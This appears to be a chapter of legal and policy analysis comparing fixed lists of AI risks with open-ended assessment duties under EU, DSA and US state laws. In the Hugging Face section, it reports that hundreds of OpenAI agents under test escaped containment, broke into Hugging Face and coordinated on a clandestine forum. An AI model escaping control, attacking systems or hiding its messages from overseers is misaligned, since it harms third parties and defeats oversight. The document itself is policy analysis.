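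## Whether fixed lists or open duties find more risks

The dispute over fixed lists of AI risks is largely a new version of an old argument about whether rules or standards work better. A *rule* has its content from the start, while a *standard* gets much of its content later, when a regulator or court applies it. Lawyers would call California's closed definition of catastrophic risk a rule, because companies can work out most of their duties before they train a model. They would call the EU AI Act's phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" a standard. If the EU courts ever rule on what it means, companies will learn part of what the Act required of them only after they have acted.

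### Rules, standards and catch-all clauses

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules cost more to write because legislators have to work out the answer in advance. Standards cost more to use because every company has to guess how a court would apply them, and a court may then have to apply them. Companies are also more likely to obey a rule, since they can find out cheaply what it requires. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question will come up often, while a standard is better for questions that come up rarely.

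This reasoning supports the EU Code's mixed design. Every developer of an advanced model has to ask whether the model could help with a cyberattack, so it makes sense for the drafters to answer once for everyone. Few developers will find that their model poses an unusual danger to animals, so a detailed rule on that danger would probably take more work to write than it saved.

Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided. That distinction matters for California, whose definition of covered risks probably leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. Legislators could add those attacks in one sentence and still have a closed list. They would need an open duty only for dangers they can't yet describe.

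An open duty also lets a developer describe a risk in whichever way makes the duty lightest, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that reinforced delusions. The developer can do this because it knows much more than the regulator about how its model behaves and what a test would cost. It has less room to do this when the law names the risk.

A catch-all clause adds a standard to the end of a rule, but courts often read it narrowly. Under the principle of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", they interpret general words in light of the specific items before them. A court applying a park's ban on "lions, tigers and other animals" would probably not extend it to hamsters. SB 1047's catch-all clause followed items on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model, so a court might have limited it to sudden, violent harms. The clause would probably have covered a danger similar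 to those listed, but not a slow rise in unemployment.

The principle has less force when the general duty comes first, followed by a list of items it must include. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is structured this way, and platforms have reported under it long enough to provide some evidence.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess any systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The assessment must include four broad categories:

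- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and well-being.

Like the Code, the DSA lists some risks and requires a wider search for others. But under the DSA, a platform doesn't have to show that a risk is specific to advanced technology, and it must publish its assessments.

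The national regulators that enforce the DSA sit on the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which published its second report on these risks in July. The Board used published assessments for 25 services and evidence from more than 30 outside organisations. The report's chapter on risks has 16 subsections, from hate speech to consumer protection, all within the four named categories.

That could mean that the categories cover everything important, or that hardly anyone looked beyond them. The report doesn't show which, because the Board arranged the chapter in the order of Article 34. It also covered only the "most prominent and recurrent" risks, so it would probably have left out a new risk that only one platform had noticed.

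Within the categories, however, platforms and outside organisations found many risks that legislators could not have named. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Board for Digital Services now describes concerns about sexual deepfakes, chatbots' effects on children's mental well-being, and AI tools that write realistic fake reviews in large numbers. The law covered these without being amended. California's list could not have covered new harms as easily, because its items describe specific conduct and a minimum amount of damage.

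The Board also included risks that platforms had not identified if several independent experts corroborated them. It doesn't say how many of these risks it included, although that number would be the best available measure of how much the companies' own searches miss.

Naming a category does seem to ensure that companies mention it. Every provider reported risks from illegal content, which the law names. In May 2026, in its first decision against a company under the risk-assessment rules, the Commission found that Temu, an online marketplace, had failed to diligently identify and assess the risk of illegal products on its site and the resulting harm to consumers. Naming illegal content in the law had not produced a good assessment, but Temu could hardly dispute that the category applied to it. The Commission has not yet decided a case about a risk outside the named categories.

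Companies can also narrow a broad category to its most familiar part. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, examines how platforms handled civic discourse and elections in their first two rounds of reports. It recommends that platforms broaden their idea of civic discourse beyond election integrity. It also concludes that the second round consolidated the first and was not a step in a learning process. If that is typical, companies under an open duty may find few new risks after the first year.

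Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risks better than its AI Act does. They argue that both laws overlook large-scale hallucinations, in which models state false things as fact, and dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. They also summarise other scholars' criticism that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what an open list means.

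Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a *convergence problem*. A computer scientist studying a video app might find that its recommendations favour extreme content, while a sociologist might find that it isolates teenagers from their friends. Both can be right, and a regulator has no principled way to decide which account the company should have used. The drafters of a fixed list make that choice themselves, though not necessarily on better evidence.

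### Risks beyond the Code's four

The Code's open search has produced much less than the DSA's, at least in public. The count below uses the published frameworks of four companies that signed the Code's safety chapter.

| Company | Risks in its published frameworks | Risks beyond the Code's four |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | None |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | None, if automated research counts as a route to loss of control |
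| Anthropic | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage; loss of control; automated AI research | None, on the same condition |
| xAI | Malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | None |

The total is zero. It would be one if automated AI research counted as a separate risk, but under the Code it doesn't. Anthropic and xAI each list fewer than four risks, because neither includes manipulation.

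METR's 2025 comparison of twelve company policies gives a slightly higher count because two of the policies covered discrimination. But METR compared the wording of the policies, so its count doesn't show whether either company had tested a model for discrimination.

A company's framework describes its general approach, whereas the Code requires an open search for risks for each model, which the company explains in its Model Report to the AI Office. One of those reports could contain a careful assessment of mental health or privacy risks without outsiders knowing. The count of zero is therefore good evidence about what companies will commit to in public, but weaker evidence about what they find.

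Companies such as OpenAI also do safety work on harms they don't classify as systemic, but the Code's requirements for a full assessment don't apply to that work. A company can run a short bias test, publish the score and release the model whatever the result.

### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office could find out what companies had rejected by asking them. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, gives the date as 24 August. An article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the requests had gone out, so the earlier date is much more likely.

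Accounts of the number of recipients also differ. Borak reported more than 30 companies in total, while Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright questions alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 had received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly match Borak's total.

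Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, gives the most detailed public description of the safety questions. The office asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and how they protect their buildings and computers. It also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, how they respond to those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The list doesn't include a question about how companies identify risks.

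It is quite possible that the AI Office has asked a company why it rejected mental health or discrimination as a risk, but there is no public account of this. The question may have been in the office's letters. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess those risks. The office may also have raised the subject privately in technical compliance dialogues, where it discusses companies' methods with them. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance, and has used them since 2025 to improve how providers assess risks.

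The reported questions suggest that the office started with duties it could check easily, such as giving an outside evaluator access to a model. To challenge a company's decision to reject a risk, the office would need its own evidence that the harm was systemic, and probably several months of specialist work.

This is the work that Kaplow said applying a standard requires, and the office has few people to do it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 of the office's staff work in the AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If about 40 people have to oversee ten companies that each release several models a year, they are unlikely to re-examine many rejected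 candidates.

Recent events can also affect which risks officials focus on. In October, Virkkunen said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity but warned of biological weapons in the future, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks during the summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what the companies had since corrected, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

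### The Hugging Face breach under three kinds of duty

The best known of those incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running security tests on its models in a controlled environment. More than 700 AI agents got out and together broke into Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The table shows what each of the three designs would have required in this case. The last row is hypothetical, because no law in this comparison consists of an open-ended duty alone.

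| Duty | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's definition | Set out how OpenAI assesses unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control, but only on a catastrophic scale | Probably no report, unless the breach injured someone or involved a certain kind of deception |
| EU Code | Assess cyber offence and loss of control, with no minimum damage | Report a serious incident, and consider it in the next search for risks |
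| Open-ended duty | Look for any foreseeable serious danger, including dangers from the tests themselves | Explain why the search missed or rejected this one |

The agents' conduct fits California's definition well, because they attacked computers without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The state's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it didn't matter that this was a test. But the breach isn't known to have killed anyone, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The law only required OpenAI to consider disasters of that size beforehand.

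California's reporting rules might still have applied through the item on deception, which exempts tests designed to provoke deception. DN reports that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a clandestine forum. OpenAI could argue that the agents were merely communicating, or that the test was meant to provoke hostile behaviour. The attorney general could answer that a test of hacking isn't a test of whether models will deceive the people running it, and this seems the better argument.

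The Code deals better with the scale of the event, since neither of its two relevant entries has a damage threshold, but timing is a problem. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the EU would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the AI Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers, the article adds, think the Act covers only models already on the market. Even on the official's broader reading, the Act starts to apply to a test only after the developer has failed to contain the model.

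Afterwards, the Code's reporting duty only partly worked. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese newspapers that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked complete information. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A list of reportable incidents can't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

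An open-ended duty would have helped only if OpenAI had searched well and taken the result seriously. OpenAI had some of the necessary information, since its own research categories already covered similar dangers. The European Commission had said it would consider strategies for the risks of AI agents "if need be". A paper by Hacker and colleagues for a June conference had listed coordinated failures among many autonomous agents as a type of systemic risk.

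A diligent team could therefore have foreseen that a large group of agents might cooperate to leave a test. But OpenAI had already decided not to track the related dangers. It could have made the same decision under an open-ended duty, and a regulator would have had to prove the decision unreasonable. That is much easier to prove after the breach, partly because of hindsight.

The case is weaker evidence against fixed lists than it first appears. Cyberattack and loss of control were both on the lists, and OpenAI was running security tests when the breach happened. The test's containment failed, and agents cooperated on a scale that tests of a single model would not reveal. A better risk scenario within a listed domain could have covered both problems. An open search might have prompted someone to write that scenario, but so could a more detailed entry on loss of control.

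### Predictions and missing data

Supporters of fixed lists predict that companies will assess what the law names and little else. That prediction has held up well so far. The published frameworks of four signatories contain no risks beyond the four in the Code, and OpenAI restored manipulation to a list only after the Code made it compulsory. The Temu decision fits the prediction that regulators will find it easier to enforce duties about named risks, although it is only one case.

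Supporters of open duties predict that lists will miss new dangers. The DSA reports partly support this, since they describe harms from generative AI that the legislators of 2022 could not have listed individually. But those harms appeared under named headings, so the reports support broad categories more clearly than a duty with no categories. The Hugging Face breach also supports the prediction only in part, for the same reason.

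Comparing the DSA with the Code is flawed because they differ in more than their lists. Under the DSA, platforms publish their assessments, so outside organisations can point out what is missing. The Code has a specificity test, and reports under it are largely confidential. The Code's search for risks might look just as productive if companies published their candidate risks, or the DSA's might produce much less if platforms didn't have to publish their assessments. On present evidence, publication probably matters at least as much as the wording of the duty.

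To get better data, the AI Office would need records of the risks that the company considered for each model, those it accepted as systemic, and the tests it ran. The office could then compare these records with the serious incidents of the next two or three years.

Suppose 40 serious incidents occur, 28 of them within the four named risks and 12 outside. If companies had listed the risks behind nine of the 12 as candidates but accepted only one as systemic, the search would be working but the test for what counts as systemic would be too strict. If they had listed the risks behind only two of the 12, the search would be failing, and a longer list of compulsory risks would be the better remedy. If instead nearly all 40 incidents had fallen within the four named risks, the drafters would have chosen well and the open search would add little.

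Martino Lena's proposed public taxonomy of developers' value judgements could supply part of this record. It would follow the Code's existing stages, starting with risk identification, and let the office see which companies are consistent outliers. If nine of ten signatories accepted discrimination as a systemic risk and one rejected it, the office would know to question that one first.

Incident counts would still be biased towards harms that are easy to notice. A company can detect a break-in to another firm's computers, or the victim will report it, but a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to one ethnic group may do so for years before anyone measures it. To correct for this, the office could randomly choose a few risks that companies had rejected and pay outside experts to test for them. Its contract for sociotechnical risks would be a reasonable place to start.

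## How risk domains are added and removed

If companies kept missing the same danger, someone would have to add it to a list of risks to assess. A British minister could do that in an afternoon, while changing the EU's definition of systemic risk could take three years. Most regimes specify who decides, but hardly any specify what evidence the decision requires.

In automated AI research, models do much of the work of building better models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already assess it under their own policies, but none of the laws and codes compared here treats it as a separate risk domain. The first draft of the EU Code did, but the drafters later moved it under loss of control.

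### Amending the AI Act

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the AI Act, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, from April 2021 to August 2024. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took about eight months, from November 2025 to 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators had an unusual reason to hurry, because the duties for high-risk AI systems that they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

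Besides that delay, the Omnibus adds two practices to the Act's list of prohibitions from 2 December 2026. One is using AI to create or alter realistic intimate or sexual content showing a recognisable person without their explicit consent. The other is generating child sexual abuse material. Legal 500 explains that a provider can break these rules even if it didn't design its system for the purpose, as long as such output is reasonably foreseeable, people can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company that merely uses the system is liable only if it does so to make such material.

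The prohibitions have a similar effect to a duty to assess the risk, because a company that sells an image generator can't know whether its safeguards are adequate unless it tests them. The new rules also avoid the specificity problem in the Code, where a company could argue that older models make intimate images too. They apply to AI systems of any size.

The Omnibus appears not to have changed the definition of systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses, but that review doesn't cover systemic risk. The definition should come up in the general evaluation of the Act, which is first due by August 2029.

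### Faster routes in the EU

The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 computing operations by *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under a power in the original law. It first consults national experts, and the Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, a period they can extend by another three. Changing the threshold affects which models the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, not which risks their providers must assess. But if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a provider whose model fell between the two figures would no longer have to assess any of the four compulsory risks, unless the Commission designated the model on other grounds.

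Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office and the AI Board monitor whether the Code is adequate, and the AI Office can encourage and facilitate updates. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed "emerging systemic risks" among the reasons for an update, along with new technology, new standards and changes in society. It also said that signatories would have to sign any update. A company that objected to a fifth compulsory risk could therefore refuse to sign the update, and the AI Office would have to decide whether following the old version was still enough to show compliance with the Act.

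To reduce the need for frequent amendments, the drafters recommended that the Code refer to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases, risk registers, technical standards and AI Office guidance. A company required to consult a risk register must then consider new entries as they appear, without any amendment to the Code. The final text partly does this by requiring signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they list candidate risks. The drafters also thought that models used as agents might eventually need their own set of measures, and the Hugging Face breach has made that suggestion more pressing.

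The original Code took about ten months from the first plenary meeting to publication. The drafters received 354 responses to their survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. Adding one domain should be quicker, perhaps six months, although the argument over discrimination shows that even a few words can take a long time to agree on. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a review of the four risks.

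If a review begins, companies may first hear of it through the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. The Taskforce is a practical place to find out whether companies would sign a Code with a longer list of risks, but its members are poorly placed to choose those risks because they would have to pay for the extra tests.

The next list of risks may come from a European harmonised standard instead of a code. The third draft of the Code described it as a possible bridge until such a standard exists. Once one does, companies that follow it will get the presumption of conformity that the Code doesn't provide, and the members of a standards committee will have considerable influence over which risks companies assess.

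Commission guidance is quicker than any of these. The Commission could publish its view that automated AI research meets the Act's three tests for a systemic risk. That wouldn't bind the EU courts, but a company would be reluctant to disagree with the body that can fine it.

The independent scientific panel can also send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the heavier duties. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Office can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model. An alert concerns a particular model and doesn't add a risk to the list, but several alerts about the same danger would be a strong argument for updating the Code.

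### California's yearly review leaves out the risks

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to some of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies this requirement to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

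The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of academics, companies and the open-source community, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it. These are sensible factors for deciding who should have duties, but none concerns whether the law covers the right risks. The department can comment on the list of risks but is not required to.

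The department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but not the risks the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

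Adding a domain in California therefore takes a new act. SB 53 took just under nine months from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September, and came into force the following January. An amendment would have to change two definitions of catastrophic risk, because the act's whistleblower rules have their own. If legislators changed only the main one, an employee who warned of a danger from the new domain might have weaker protection than one who warned of a cyberattack.

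Legislators will also get little evidence about unlisted risks from the state's reporting system. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. But most of those incidents involve a catastrophic risk, or an injury caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control. If a model manipulated voters, no developer would have to report it, so the summary could make the existing list look complete.

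### New York's rulemaking power and the Illinois statute

New York's RAISE Act gives more power to officials. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) supports that description for reporting, but not for the list of risks. The office may adopt rules to implement the law and may consider extra reporting and publication requirements that help safety and transparency, but the text doesn't mention any power to change definitions.

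The office could still affect what the definition covers by interpreting it. For example, it could adopt a rule that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful human oversight", so that the definition would cover cyberattacks that hackers direct. Developers might challenge that rule, but the phrase needs some interpretation, which is a normal part of implementing a law.

Adding manipulation would be much harder to defend. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a health agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A court could easily take the same view of an agency that added a fourth item to the legislature's list of three.

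The office has a better chance of requiring disclosure. It could make large developers publish whether they assess automated AI research and, if so, how. A company that doesn't could comply by saying so publicly. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that the department's rules are subject to notice and public comment, so even a disclosure rule would take several months.

From January 2028, the New York office must also publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the law. It can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition of catastrophic risk, so New York's review is broader than California's. The legislature can act quickly if it agrees with the governor. The bill that replaced the original RAISE Act appeared on 8 January 2026, and Governor Hochul signed it 11 weeks later, on 27 March, though she had made the deal with legislators before the bill appeared.

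Illinois requires a similar report starting a year later, in January 2029. The Illinois General Assembly assigned it to the state's emergency management agency, which must consult the attorney general and may recommend updates to any part of the act. The statute gives no one the power to change the definition by regulation. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required a technology department to review "definitions and standards".

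The Illinois act also moved quickly at the end, although the whole process took about 17 months. The bill had been in the legislature since January 2025. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, and both houses had adopted it by 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The governor signed it less than six weeks later.

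### Federal attempts to displace the state lists

Congress could remove all three state lists at once. Under *pre-emption*, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it or that Congress has chosen to displace. California's act expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to block those laws through that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws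 that the administration considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought over it. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

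In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The sponsors said it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics replied that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

The draft would have replaced them with a federal definition of catastrophic risk that used California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action in its summary, but not evading a developer's control, which the state laws list separately. The news summary may have left that item out, but a single omission from a national definition could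 remove a domain in three states.

In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means later than the federal law, existing state lists would stay in force but legislators could not add to them. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that switches to *floor pre-emption*, under which state laws more protective than the federal law would still apply. The full text was not yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

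A federal floor would let states add risks, but courts might disagree about what counts as more protection. Suppose the federal law lists three risks and requires an audit every six months, while a state law lists five and requires no audits. A court that compares the laws as a whole may find the federal one stronger and strike down the state's. If it compares them item by item, the state can keep the two extra risks.

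Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies can't keep up with 50 sets of state laws. This argument is weak for catastrophic risk, because the three states with frontier AI laws use almost identical definitions of it. It is a fair complaint about AI law in general, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone.

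The revised bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can't pass them alone, and Trump can veto any that pass. The state lists are therefore safer than they were in June, though a deal is still possible.

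### Making automated AI research mandatory

Testing institutes, standards bodies and companies can change their lists without legislation. In the UK, a minister can change the testing institute's remit by announcing it. Standards bodies revise their documents through drafts and consultations, although governments can tell them what to change, as the White House did with NIST. Companies can rewrite their policies whenever their leaders agree, but under the state laws, a large developer must publish and justify any material change to the framework those laws require within 30 days of making it.

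The table applies these procedures to automated AI research. The times are estimates from how long earlier changes took.

| Route | Steps | Likely time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the AI Act | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and member states agree | 8 months at best, more often 2 to 3 years | All providers of models with systemic risk must assess it |
| EU delegated act | The Commission adopts; the Parliament and member states may object | 6 to 12 months | No new domain |
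| Update the Code | Drafting and consultation; the Commission and AI Board assess the text; companies sign | 6 to 10 months | Companies that sign must assess it |
| Commission guidance | The Commission drafts and publishes | 2 to 6 months | Companies find it harder to reject the risk |
| Scientific panel alert | The panel gives reasons; the AI Office decides whether to investigate | Weeks | The office may examine one model |
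| State law in California, New York or Illinois | Both houses pass a bill; the governor signs | 3 months with a prior deal, otherwise 9 to 17 | Large developers in that state must address it |
| New York regulation | The office proposes a rule; the public comments | 4 to 9 months | Probably a duty to disclose, at most |
| Federal law | Both houses pass a bill; the president signs | A year or more, if at all | Depends on the text |
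| UK ministerial mandate | The minister announces it; the institute builds tests | A day, then several months | The institute studies it, with no duty on developers |
| Chinese national standard | TC260 drafts and consults; the standards authority publishes | 1 to 2 years | Providers would test for it before filing |
| Company policy | Staff propose; leaders approve | Days to months | The company commits itself |

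In the EU, the updated Code is probably the best place to add automated research as a risk domain. The new entry could reuse wording from the first draft, and companies already have some of the tests. Automated research also meets the specificity criterion more easily than discrimination does, since weak models can't do the research. The entry would mainly make companies consider risks beyond loss of control, such as whether faster research would help attackers.

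The obvious amendment to California's law, adding "conducting AI research with no meaningful human oversight" as a fourth kind of model conduct, would achieve very little. The law would still require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident involving that conduct. Designing a successor model would not itself kill anyone, and any deaths would come months later from what the successor did. That would probably be a cyberattack or a weapon, which the list already covers.

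Legislators would do better to leave the definition alone and amend the section on frameworks, which already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally. They could require developers to also measure how much of their AI research their models can do unaided, whether or not they can trace a path to a particular disaster. Harm thresholds suit dangers that cause harm directly, but automated AI research makes other dangers arrive sooner, so developers should have a duty to measure the capability itself.

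### Review dates, incident triggers and sunset clauses

A fixed review date is the easiest reform, and the US states already have a version of it. Officials have to review the law even without a scandal, and legislators get a report that they can turn into a bill. California could fix the main gap by adding "catastrophic risk" to the three definitions that the Department of Technology reviews. But legislators can ignore the report. A stronger version would require the department to list the risks it considered and rejected, so that critics could dispute specific decisions.

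Yearly reviews may also be too slow. Illinois's first report is due two and a half years after the governor signed the act, long enough for several generations of models. An *incident trigger* would reduce the delay by starting a review after any serious incident. An agency might have 90 days after a major AI accident to recommend whether the list should change. After the Hugging Face breach, the agency could have considered whether cooperation among hundreds of agents needed its own entry.

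An incident trigger works only for harms that people notice and report. Under California's current rules, the agency would mostly hear about risks already on the list. A harm would also have to happen first, and automated research might cause none until it was too late to do much about it. Officials could also overreact to a dramatic event and assign scarce testers to a danger that engineers had already fixed.

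A trigger based on companies' own policies would avoid some of these problems. The rule could require the agency to consider a new domain once three large developers had adopted it. Automated AI research would already qualify. Manipulation might not qualify, because OpenAI dropped it from its voluntary policy and lists it only in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. But companies might hesitate to add a risk voluntarily if they knew assessing it could become compulsory. The rule would discourage them less if it started a review instead of adding the risk automatically.

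A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June draft in Congress included one that would have ended both the duties on developers and the freeze on the broadest state powers after three years. This limit is reasonable for the freeze, because it prevents Congress from blocking the states indefinitely while doing nothing itself. States that had not repealed their laws could probably have resumed enforcing them once the freeze ended.

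A three-year expiry is less reasonable for the duties. If Congress were deadlocked in the third year, companies would no longer have to assess nerve agents and cyberattacks, even though nobody had decided that these were safe. Three years without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the duties were unnecessary, though legislators could easily mistake it for strong evidence. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 94% chance of not happening in three years.

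### Making removal harder than addition

In the best-known cases, institutions have mostly used fast procedures to shorten their lists. A minister used a press release to exclude bias from the UK institute's work, the Code's drafters dropped discrimination between two drafts, and OpenAI removed persuasion when it revised its policy. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which added manipulation. California has neither added nor removed a domain since 2025, probably because doing so takes an act of the legislature.

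One option is to set different rules for adding and removing risks. The AI Act already does this for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software. The Commission can add a use to the list by delegated act if it falls within the listed areas and poses enough risk. To remove one, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses significant risks and that the deletion won't reduce the overall level of protection. The Act has no equivalent procedure for systemic risks. Legislators could create one by moving the Code's four risks into an annex and giving the Commission the same powers over it.

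Another model comes from US drug law, which lets the attorney general place a dangerous new drug under the strictest controls for two years, with a possible third, while officials complete the normal review. A state agency could have a similar power to add an AI risk temporarily. Developers would start testing within weeks, and the entry would lapse unless legislators or a full rulemaking confirmed it. A sunset clause makes more sense here than in the June draft because it limits how long an emergency decision that few people have examined can last.

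Under such a system, lists would tend to grow. A full assessment under the Code can take skilled staff about a month, so an outdated entry takes time away from more important dangers. Officials may also hesitate to add a risk if they know they can't easily remove it. These are good reasons to allow removal, but they don't justify removing a domain by press release. A regulator that wants to drop a domain could publish its evidence, take comments and wait a year while companies keep testing. If the domain is obsolete, the extra year would add a few weeks of unnecessary work per model.
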